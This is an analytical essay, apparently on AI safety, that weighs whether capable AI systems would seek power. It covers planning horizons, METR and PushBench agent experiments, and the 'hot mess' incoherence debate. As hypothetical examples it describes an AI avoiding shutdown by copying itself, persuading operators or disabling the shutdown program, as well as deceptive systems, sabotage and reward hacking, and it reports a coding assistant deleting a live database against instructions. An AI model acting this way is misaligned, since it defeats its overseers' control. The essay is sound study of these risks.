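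Neither list marks the exact point at which a system becomes dangerous. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith says he has not found a level of capability that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists. He deliberately chose a low threshold, so his report covers some systems that might not be very threatening.

### How far ahead the system has to care

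Power is useful for bringing about outcomes, so a system has reason to seek it only if some part of its motivation concerns outcomes in the world. A translation program that aims only at a faithful translation, with no preference about what readers do with it, would not meet this condition. The condition comes in degrees, and a little concern for outcomes may be enough. That concern also need not be a final goal. Suppose an AI system wants only to act as an imaginary judge would approve. If the judge would approve of its ending a famine, power would be useful to it for doing so.

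The system must also care about outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and then use it. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes. Breaking into other computers for extra processing power might help, but the system would not have time to benefit from it.

A discount factor, like the γ in Turner and colleagues' definition of power, makes this condition exact. If an agent multiplies the value of an outcome by g for every step it has to wait, it gives up 1 unit of value now for m units after k steps only if:

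m × gᵏ > 1

The table shows how large m has to be.

| Discount factor per step | Payoff after 5 steps | After 50 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.9 | 1.69 | 194 | about 8 × 10²² |
| g = 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.65 | 152 |
| g = 0.999 | 1.005 | 1.05 | 1.65 |

An agent with a discount factor of g = 0.9 per step ignores nearly everything 50 steps ahead, because a payoff that far off must be 194 times as large as what the agent gives up for it now. With g = 0.99, the payoff need only be 65 per cent larger. The two agents would behave almost identically in tasks that last only a step or two, so short tests could easily miss the difference.

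In the first column, where seizing power pays off within five steps, even the impatient agent needs a return of only 1.69. How much patience a system needs therefore depends on how quickly it can gain and use power, and a more capable system may need less. Russell's coffee robot is an extreme case, since disabling the off switch pays off within minutes. Carlsmith expects that gaining power on a large scale usually takes longer, and has in mind systems that pursue objectives over more than a month. If each step is a day, the agent with g = 0.9 would need a return of about 24 to wait 30 days, and the agent with g = 0.99 would need 1.35.

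A constant discount factor g is a simplification, since no single value describes people who are more impatient about delays that start today than about later ones.

Developers have limited reasons to build very patient systems. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI systems that care about the unlimited future, since few customers want to "make as much money as possible for me over all time". Much useful work, such as checking code for hidden security holes, needs little foresight, and systems limited to such work could help guard against more dangerous ones. But helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio requires planning further ahead.

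A long horizon might also arise by accident, for example if training for harmlessness gave a system the goal of preventing harm in the distant future. Carlsmith thinks this arguably happened to Anthropic's model Claude in an experiment by Anthropic and Redwood Research.

### Whether the attempt is worth making

A system could meet all six of these conditions and still have no good reason to seek power. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Besides the odds, her decision depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

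To see how these combine, suppose that keeping her job is worth 10 to her, escaping with the money 30, and failure −20, and that being dishonest subtracts 8 whether she succeeds or fails. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the theft is worth ½ × 30 + ½ × (−20) − 8 = −3, so she stays in her job. She would prefer stealing only if the chance of success were above 76 per cent, or above 56 per cent if she hated her job so much that keeping it was worth nothing to her.

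Each of the four attitudes comes in degrees, although the comparison between the two options ends in a choice. An AI system that sees a way to gain power lacks the incentive to take it if it would rather do its assigned work or expects people to stop it. Developers can therefore change what the system wants or make rogue options less promising. Societies do both with crime by teaching children that it is wrong and making it difficult.

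The comparison changes if a system can take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system has little to fear from failure, and if it is averse to some methods, it can probably find others. If the theft were certain to succeed and had no drawbacks, the employee would compare 30 with 10 and steal. Carlsmith concludes that even a fairly weak interest in power could be enough to make such a system take over. Unless takeover is easy and possible in many ways, the step from "power would be useful" to "the system will seize it" needs much more support.

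He expects AI companies to meet the conditions on planning and motivation, or something close to them, just by trying to build good assistants and employees. He finds it much less clear that the incentives will favour seeking power, even for AI systems far more intelligent than people.

### Small errors over many steps

Coherence, like the planning horizon, has a threshold that depends on the length of the plan. Suppose a plan has 500 steps and any uncorrected slip ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the plan with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Raising the per-step rate to 99.9 per cent, a change that would be hard to notice over a few steps, raises the probability of completing the plan to about 61 per cent.

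Correcting errors can have the same effect as making fewer of them. If the first agent slips as often as before but learns to catch and repair nine in ten of its slips, only one step in a thousand contains an uncorrected error, and its chance of success rises from 0.7 to 61 per cent.

The agent with 99 per cent reliability per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step plan, and the agent with 99.9 per cent reliability has an even chance of finishing a 693-step plan. Cutting the rate of uncorrected errors to a tenth lets an agent finish plans ten times as long with the same chance of success.

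An agent that knows it is unreliable also has less reason to make the attempt. The agent with g = 0.99 would wait 50 steps for a payoff of 1.65. If it knows that each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong and that a single error would leave it with nothing, the payoff has to exceed 2.73.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that errors occur independently. Real tasks have hard and easy parts, and an agent that has misunderstood its goal will make the same mistake repeatedly. The calculation shows how fast small errors can accumulate, but measuring what agents can complete requires experiments.

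### How long a task current models can complete

The best-known experiments come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures difficulty by how long people take. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) reported that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

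Progress has since been fast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could already do most of METR's tasks. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain, because when METR updated its method in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

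Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.6, and METR has had to extend its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, found that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's new collection of tasks includes much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check, but did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

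Performance on real work shows a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post of 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human task times, which METR had treated as exact. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that would mean a horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons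 by 28 to 47 per cent.

A success rate of 50 per cent is also a low standard for seeking power, where one failure might alert everyone. If errors were equally likely at every moment, a model that succeeded at 50 per cent of 12-hour tasks would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes.

Errors do not seem to follow such a simple pattern, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than 2-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Difficulty therefore increased much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in length. Fithian recommends reading any time horizon together with a plot of task difficulty against length.

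### Whether agents keep going until the work is done

METR's tasks require both skill and persistence, so a model may fail because part of the work is too hard for it. In *Push Your Agent* (May 2026), Cai, Zhu and colleagues tried to isolate persistence with a benchmark called PushBench. Each task consists of many simple pieces of work, and the agent succeeds only if it completes a required number of different ones.

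In the main experiment, an agent had to search one of three software projects for 10, 25, 50 or 100 files or other items that fitted a description. An automatic checker accepted or rejected each submission. Each target number had nine tasks, and those with a target of 100 had a limit of 180 steps. The researchers ran three OpenAI models inside several kinds of control software, which passes a model's decisions to its tools and returns the results. The table gives the share of the 36 tasks that each combination of model and control software completed. The runs with general memory used a different agent framework from the others.

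| Model | Basic software | Software that blocks early finishing | Basic software with general memory | Software that tracks progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3% | 8% | 6% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 33% | 47% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 47% | 72% | 69% |

Agents made some progress in most of the tasks they failed. With the basic software, 88 per cent of the items GPT-4.1 mini submitted were repeats of its earlier submissions. Preventing agents from stopping early helped only somewhat, because they could spend the remaining steps repeating themselves. The tracking software removed duplicates, moved on to pages of search results the agent had not seen, and kept count of what was left. General memory, which only records earlier actions and results, barely helped the weakest model but worked about as well as tracking for the strongest.

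A second experiment replaced searching with small tasks, such as correcting a file's metadata. With the basic software, no model completed a single task. With tracking, they completed between 25 and 50 per cent, and the weakest model did best. These results are hard to interpret as a measure of the models' persistence, because GPT-5.4 had no tasks accepted with the basic software but completed 46 per cent when another system gave it memory. The failures with the basic software probably reflect a poor match between the model and the software around it.

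Cai and colleagues also tried the larger searches with two commercial coding agents, Claude Code (running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (running GPT-5.4). Both completed seven of nine tasks with a target of 50 items, but only three of nine with a target of 100. Telling them to keep a checklist did not change the number of successes.

If the agents were equally likely to slip on every item, seven successes out of nine at 50 items would imply about 99.5 per cent reliability per item, and we would expect five or six successes out of nine at 100 items. The agents did worse than that at 100 items, but nine tasks are too few to rule out chance. The researchers warn against treating the results as general weaknesses of these products, and both companies have since released stronger models.

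### Why finishing a long task does not show concern for the distant future

In February 2025, Carlsmith thought that existing agents already met four of the conditions at least weakly: they could plan, act on their plans, follow through, and aim at outcomes. He found it harder to judge whether they considered rogue options and looked far enough ahead. Only tests that give models an opportunity to seek power can help much with the question of rogue options. Task time horizons don't settle how far ahead agents look, because they measure how much work a system can complete rather than how distant an outcome can influence its choices. Completing 12 hours of work therefore doesn't establish that a model cares about something 12 hours away.

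A system can complete long work without caring about the result. A bricklayer who thinks only of today's wages can spend years on a cathedral, as long as someone else has the plans and assigns each day's work. A model that cares only about doing the next item well could likewise finish a list of 100 items if its software kept presenting the next one. Tracking software raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate on PushBench from 3 to 72 per cent without changing the model, so the improvement cannot have come from the model caring more about the outcome.

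The hours also refer to how long the work would take a person. A model may do 12 hours' worth of programming in much less time, so even one that aims at the finished program may be looking only a short way ahead. It also need not care what happens after it finishes, including whether anyone runs the program or whether the system itself still exists.

Better evidence would come from what a system gives up now for a later gain. If an agent sacrifices 1 unit of value now for 2 units after 50 steps, its discount factor must be above 0.986. An agent that writes tests before a program makes a similar trade on a small scale, delaying visible progress to prevent later errors. But it may have learned this as a good programming habit, and the benefit still falls within the assigned task. To show concern beyond the task, the agent would have to accept a worse result now for a later outcome that nobody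 had asked it to pursue.

An AI system that performs poorly on long tasks could still have goals about the distant future. People can care deeply about their grandchildren's future and yet be unable to stick to a savings plan. If an AI system had a distant goal but kept losing track of its plans, better memory or error correction could make it dangerous without changing its goal.

Training a system on long tasks might make it care more about later outcomes, as well as making it better at the tasks, because a reward that comes only at the end favours early steps that help later. But Chen and colleagues find that such rewards become less informative as tasks get longer, because they do not show which steps helped. Developers respond by rewarding individual steps. This could produce systems that do long tasks well but care mainly about the next step, though no experiment described here has tested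 this.

### Capacities supplied from outside

One objection to listing the capacities a dangerous AI system must have is that something else could supply those a model lacks, as software already does. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in better control software, and that this software is often what limits an agent. Testing a model by itself therefore cannot show that every system built on it will lack persistence, because a user could later add memory and error checking.

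Carlsmith replies that the conditions should be applied to the agent as a whole, including any parts that would not be agents by themselves. The software around a model can even supply a long time horizon. If a program repeatedly instructs a model to do whatever will make a company most valuable in 20 years, the combination may pursue that distant outcome even though the model's only goal is to follow its latest instruction.

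The tracking software in PushBench is a weaker case, because it only helps an agent towards a target someone else has set. It also relies on an automatic check of each item. Cai and colleagues note that their method does not directly apply where people can judge progress only at the end. A secret attempt to gain influence over many months would rarely have an automatic check for each step.

People could also supply the missing capacities, so a catastrophe would not require any agency in the AI system itself. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had no goals of its own; people spent years planning the attack and decided what it should destroy. A government agency or a small group could similarly direct an AI system with exceptional skill at hacking, persuasion and military strategy, while choosing the goal, deciding when to act and concealing the effort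 themselves. If they succeeded, they might permanently take power from everyone else. This could happen sooner than a takeover by an AI system acting for itself, if great skill at particular tasks arrives before reliable long-term planning.

The argument is sound, but it concerns a different danger from the one Carlsmith analyses, because he does not count a system as an AI agent if people make up significant parts of it. The argument also leaves his list of capacities largely intact. Planning, persisting, caring about the outcome and judging the attempt worthwhile are all still necessary, but some of these capacities can come from the people rather than the AI system.

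*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* argues that harm from AI systems that don't seek power is easier to contain, because such systems won't resist when people try to stop them. But this doesn't help if the systems' owners resist attempts to stop them.

What can prevent a catastrophe also depends on whether the AI system or the people directing it have the capacities for long-term pursuit. People who direct an AI system have to communicate with one another, and any of them may back out or go to the police. Each can supervise only a limited number of systems at once. Governments can restrict access to the most capable models and watch for signs of misuse. An AI system that could plan and persist by itself would not need human accomplices, and the more of Carlsmith's conditions a system meets, the fewer people are needed to direct it.

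## The view that capable systems will fail incoherently

Carlsmith expects AI companies to build systems coherent enough to carry out long plans, because such systems are useful. By contrast, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed in the blog post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that more intelligent agents behave less as if they were pursuing a single goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, tested a version of this idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. If the idea is right, very capable AI systems may still do serious harm, but mostly through blunders.

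### Why intelligence might not bring coherence

An AI system that takes over the world to make paperclips has to be far more intelligent and far more single-minded than people. Sohl-Dickstein calls the second property "supercoherence" and thinks that most work on AI risk assumes it. People seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage themselves. When a language model does something unexpected, its behaviour is usually ill-conceived and would have changed with a slightly different prompt or random seed. The model is hardly ever working towards some other well-defined goal.

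A more general reason to expect incoherence is that acting only to maximise one utility function severely constrains a system. Sohl-Dickstein expects this constraint to become harder to satisfy as systems grow more complex.

Incoherence would at least be easy to notice, because an incoherent system would misbehave at every stage of its development. A coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests, and then turn on people without warning.

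### The survey

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people ranked these entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the five had also written a list. The question about coherence had three parts: how well one could explain the entity's behaviour as optimising "a single fixed utility function", how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a hot mess of self-undermining behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants the hypothesis.

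The more intelligent one group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the other group tended to judge it. This held among living creatures, among organisations and among machine learning models. The second group also judged the models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar estimated intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein describes this as a pilot study of subjective judgements by a small, homogeneous group. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. They may also have mistaken unfamiliar plans for a lack of plans. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand less of its behaviour.

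The wording of the question adds to the problem. A commenter on the LessWrong forum critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) points out that the first two parts suggest an agent with one simple goal, while the third concerns an agent that works against itself. Someone who successfully combines a career, a family and a serious interest in birds would do worse than a thermostat on the first two parts, even though they aren't working against themselves.

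Even an accurate ranking of coherence would not show which entities are dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein notes that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while a less coherent agent with an ability of 100 that applies only 30 per cent has an effectiveness of 30. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to the blog post, therefore recommends asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Another commenter on RobertM's critique grants that a nematode may be more coherent than a human, but adds that an emerging civilisation of orcas would be much better off next to the nematode.

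### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced these judgements with a measurement. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

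The totals cover all the questions in a set. At 0, the model makes the same mistakes every time. At 1, its answers are right on average, and all the error comes from inconsistency between attempts.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. One of the error measures in the paper, the Brier score, is the squared distance between the model's answer and the correct one when each is written as a list of probabilities. It gives these results for four imaginary models:

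| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The second and third models are equally accurate, but the third has a higher error-incoherence because it spreads its mistakes over more options. The fourth model has the highest of all, although it makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong. This follows from the formula. If an attempt at a single question can only succeed or fail, and succeeds with probability p, then on a scale from 0 to 1 the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so error-incoherence, which is the variance's share of the error, equals the success rate p.

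### The experiments

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The team carried them out in the summer of 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of these. There were five kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in science.
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from which the team took 5,700 questions.
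- SWE-bench, 500 real software problems on which a model edits code and unit tests check the result.
- Safety questions about matters such as self-preservation and whether the model would accept changes to its training objective.
- A synthetic task in which the team trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

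The team collected at least 30 answers to each question from each language model. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts for each. When they collected 100 answers per question from o3-mini, the overall estimates settled after about 30 answers. The team also let Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models express doubt by giving a probability for each option instead of guessing, but the pattern did not change.

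### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. This held for every model and every kind of task. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions. At a given reasoning length, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

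The team chose one of the safety questions, about being disconnected, as an example because its variance was unusually high. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. A model that answers like this has no stable stated preference about shutdown, though its questionnaire answers may differ from what it would do.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. To control for this, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The half with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this result may reflect the questions rather than a tendency of models to become less coherent as they reason. A short argument may make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one can make any of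 them look plausible.

The main trend is a real finding about how these models fail, whatever its cause, because it does not follow from the arithmetic alone. A commenter on RobertM's post calls it trivial, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes and that there is no reason for them to cause more pursuit of wrong goals. But if every unit test had the same pass rate and harder tasks only lowered it, error-incoherence would fall, since it would equal the pass rate. Hard questions can also produce consistent mistakes, for example when a common misconception leads a model to the same wrong answer each time.

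### Larger models and repeated attempts

The effect of model size is less clear. On the easiest MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions. RobertM objects that the paper's abstract emphasises the minority of results in which larger models did worse, and points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups. After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

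In the synthetic task, larger models became more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and ran each for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. The models ran without randomness, so variance here means how widely their final positions were scattered. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

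RobertM replies that the small models missed the lowest point because they could not follow the path, not because they were aiming somewhere else. The multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a high bias, but the likely cause is a false belief about chemistry. A wrong goal can also cause bias, but most of the bias in these experiments probably had other causes.

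Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4. Combining several attempts reduced it more. The researchers collected 320 answers per question from o4-mini on GPQA and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same. For example, if a model starts with a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.15, its error-incoherence is 75 per cent. Averaging 32 attempts cuts the variance to about 0.005 and the error-incoherence to 9 per cent, so nearly all the remaining error is consistent.

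Hägele and colleagues note that averaging over repeated attempts is often impractical for agents, because many actions are irreversible. A system cannot send a payment 32 times and average the results, but it can draft 32 plans for the payment before sending it once. Irreversibility therefore limits the method less when most of the work is planning. Averaging and checking also help a system with a wrong goal as much as one with a right goal, because they remove errors that would have spoiled its plans without changing its goal.

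### The forecast of industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

The paper gives two reasons beyond its experiments. First, variance builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. Second, a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step according to fixed rules, and almost no such system optimises a fixed goal. RobertM answers the second point with a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, which objects that developers do not pick systems at random. The same objection applied to Manheim's count of irrational minds. In the comments, one of the paper's authors accepts this, but says that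 nearly every interesting property takes hard work to instil and that the open question is what a powerful but still imperfect system will get wrong.

The forecast of incoherent failure covers only some goals. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, the second gap will dominate the error as variance and the first gap shrink towards zero. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. On this account, better training could produce a system that reliably pursues a goal its developers chose badly. Such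 a system would satisfy Carlsmith's condition on coherence, and the experiments give no reason to think it unlikely.

### A share is not an amount

Error-incoherence can rise even when a model becomes more consistent. Suppose one model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a better model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance. Error-incoherence rises from 25 to 80 per cent, even though the variance falls slightly and the consistent part of the error falls from 0.30 to 0.02. A rise of this kind would not support the theory that intelligent agents behave less coherently overall.

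RobertM gives the more extreme example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why anyone should find its high error-incoherence reassuring. The same author replies in the comments that this model would be much less worrying than one with the proportions reversed, because any unintended goal it pursued would vary between runs and over time.

The first half of this reply is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose a model does its job properly in nine runs out of ten and sabotages it in the other. If researchers record only success or failure, its error-incoherence is 90 per cent, like that of the fourth model in the table above. But each act of sabotage could be competent and purposeful from start to finish. A company that ran the model thousands of times a day would encounter hundreds of these acts every day, and a single one might cause a disaster.

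In another reply on RobertM's post, the team concedes that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They also mention two kinds of coherence that the study did not cover: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. Power-seeking over a long period depends mostly on these two, because a system has to keep to one plan within an attempt. Whether it would choose the same plan if restarted matters less.

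The commenter David Johnston defends the study's relevance. He argues that a very capable system with a wrong goal would know the best way to reach it and normally take it every time, so its failures should be consistent. If it picked a new goal at random whenever it lost track of the last one, it would keep undoing its own work. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against the fear that AI systems will become capable while pursuing the wrong goals, although Johnston considers them extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems. The argument is sound for a system that starts afresh each time, but a system with a lasting memory could pick its goal at random once and then keep it.

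### One goal, many methods

The variance researchers find also depends on what they record. Suppose an AI system has the goal of avoiding shutdown. In 30 runs, it copies itself to another computer ten times, talks its operators out of the shutdown ten times, and disables the shutdown program ten times. The system looks erratic if researchers record its method, but consistent if they record whether it is still running at the end.

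A commenter on RobertM's post points out that skilled play in many games requires random behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours one move will lose to an observant opponent. An excellent player therefore varies moves unpredictably, which would count as inconsistency under a measure that compares moves between games.

Conversely, a system can be consistent without pursuing any goal. RobertM notes that a broken model is perfectly coherent by the paper's definition if it always gives the same answer. *From drift to hot mess failures* describes a more common case, where a loosely worded prompt lets a model fall back on a generic response. The response is stable from run to run but may be wrong every time, so variance falls while bias rises.

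RobertM also complains that the study leaves out deceptive systems, which behave well until they can safely do otherwise. One author answers that such a system would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. This is true if the test records that outcome and gives the system a chance to bring it about. But a deceptive system would have little to gain from answering science questions wrongly or breaking unit tests, so it would do its best on them. Its remaining errors would be honest mistakes, and their mix of bias and variance would not reveal the deception.

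### What later studies found

Two studies of AI agents disagree on whether more capable systems fail less coherently. In one, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer each of 200 questions ten times. The questions required combining facts from several documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and the most consistent model. It answered 81.5 per cent correctly and averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions in ten runs. Meta's older Llama 3.1 70B answered 73.7 per cent correctly and averaged 4.2 sequences. Mehta classed 61 per cent of Claude's errors as consistently wrong, compared with 25 per cent of Llama's.

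Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points, whereas earlier work on single-step questions found gains of 5 to 17 points. Mehta argues that this is because a wrong action early on commits an agent to the wrong path. Errors build up differently in this account than in the one Hägele and colleagues give, because a bad first search can lead to the same wrong answer every time.

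Sohl-Dickstein wrote that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, people should worry more about single-minded AI systems. Mehta's results are at most weak evidence that this is happening. The runs averaged only four or five steps, and the models came from four companies, so they differed in more than ability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was slightly less accurate than Llama but more consistent. The automatic marking also made mistakes. On the hardest questions, about 30 per cent of the consistent "errors" were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

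In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found less progress. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. They scored the consistency of a model's results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. All the models scored low, and the newest did not reliably score higher. On several measures of consistency, smaller models often did at least as well as larger ones.

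This supports Hägele and colleagues' view that more capable models are not automatically more consistent. But Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem, which one would expect of a flexible agent. They also found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order.

Their paper mentions an incident that fits the forecast of accidents, in which a Replit coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. But one incident is not enough to tell whether the system would do the same thing again in the same situation, so the failure is hard to classify as bias or variance.

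### Telling incoherence from flexible pursuit

Better tests would record both what an agent does and what it achieves, and would then change its circumstances. If a system keeps reaching the same result by different routes, researchers can block the route it uses most. An agent that is pursuing the result should find another way, whereas a confused one should fail in some unrelated manner. The two explanations make different predictions about several things that researchers could measure:

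| Measurement | Incoherent agent | Agent flexibly pursuing one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Methods in repeated runs | Vary | May vary |
| Results in repeated runs | Vary | Stay the same where the goal is reachable |
| Response to a blocked route | No tendency to return to the same result | Finds another route to it |
| Unwanted actions within one run | Unrelated, or work against each other | Advance the same result |
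| Unwanted results in different tasks | Unrelated | Serve a common purpose |

The last row needs evidence from different tasks. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent can behave consistently when it repeats a task but show no common strategy across different tasks. In earlier work, consistency on a repeated task tended to rise with accuracy, but consistency across tasks did not follow accuracy in the same way. Even a common strategy would not establish a common goal, since a programmer can have the same working habits in jobs with different goals.

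Researchers would also have to look for results the agent pursues other than the one they assigned. A measure such as MEG can score any goal, but researchers have to propose the goal first. Blocking an agent's routes also helps them find goals to test, because a result that the agent keeps restoring after interference is a good candidate.

An agent with a stable goal could still look incoherent if it kept losing track of the goal. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes this failure from not looking for information and from having the wrong values, and proposes a test for each. Researchers could take a run that went wrong and repeat the goal or the relevant warning just before the wrong decision. If the agent then chose correctly, it had lost track. If not, they could offer it a way to ask for more information. If it still chose wrongly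 after both changes, that would suggest its values were the problem. The post predicts that most incoherent errors on long tasks will turn out to come from losing track. If so, better control software could remove much of the incoherence.

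## The view that rationality alone does not lead to dangerous power-seeking

An agent could reason well, stick to its plans and never lose track of its goal without wanting power over anyone. A rational agent's actions depend on everything it wants and on what it would give up by choosing each option. Several philosophers use this point against the argument that rational AI systems will seize power. If they are right, neither perfect nor partial rationality is enough on its own to make a system dangerous.

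### Finding power useful and pursuing it

Thorstad argues that predicting a catastrophe takes one more step than Bostrom's thesis, and separates three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would probably pursue so much of it that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many personal goals, but would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter to him. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Fear of failure partly explains this, but most people would also find world domination unappealing.

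Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives an example that doesn't depend on scruples. A billion dollars would help most people with their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because they value the time it would take more than the money, and they might fail. The common claim that an AI system "will be incentivised" to gain power can mean either that having power would help the system or that pursuing power is its best option. Only the second lets us predict what the system will do, and it is much harder to establish. Carlsmith's condition that the attempt must be worth making reflects the same distinction.

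Some people answer that a superintelligent agent could get power with little downside. Gallow replies that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls it small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This reply is only partly convincing, because greater skill makes failure less likely whatever the agent wants. But greater skill doesn't remove any objection the agent has to the act itself.

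### How wrong a goal has to be

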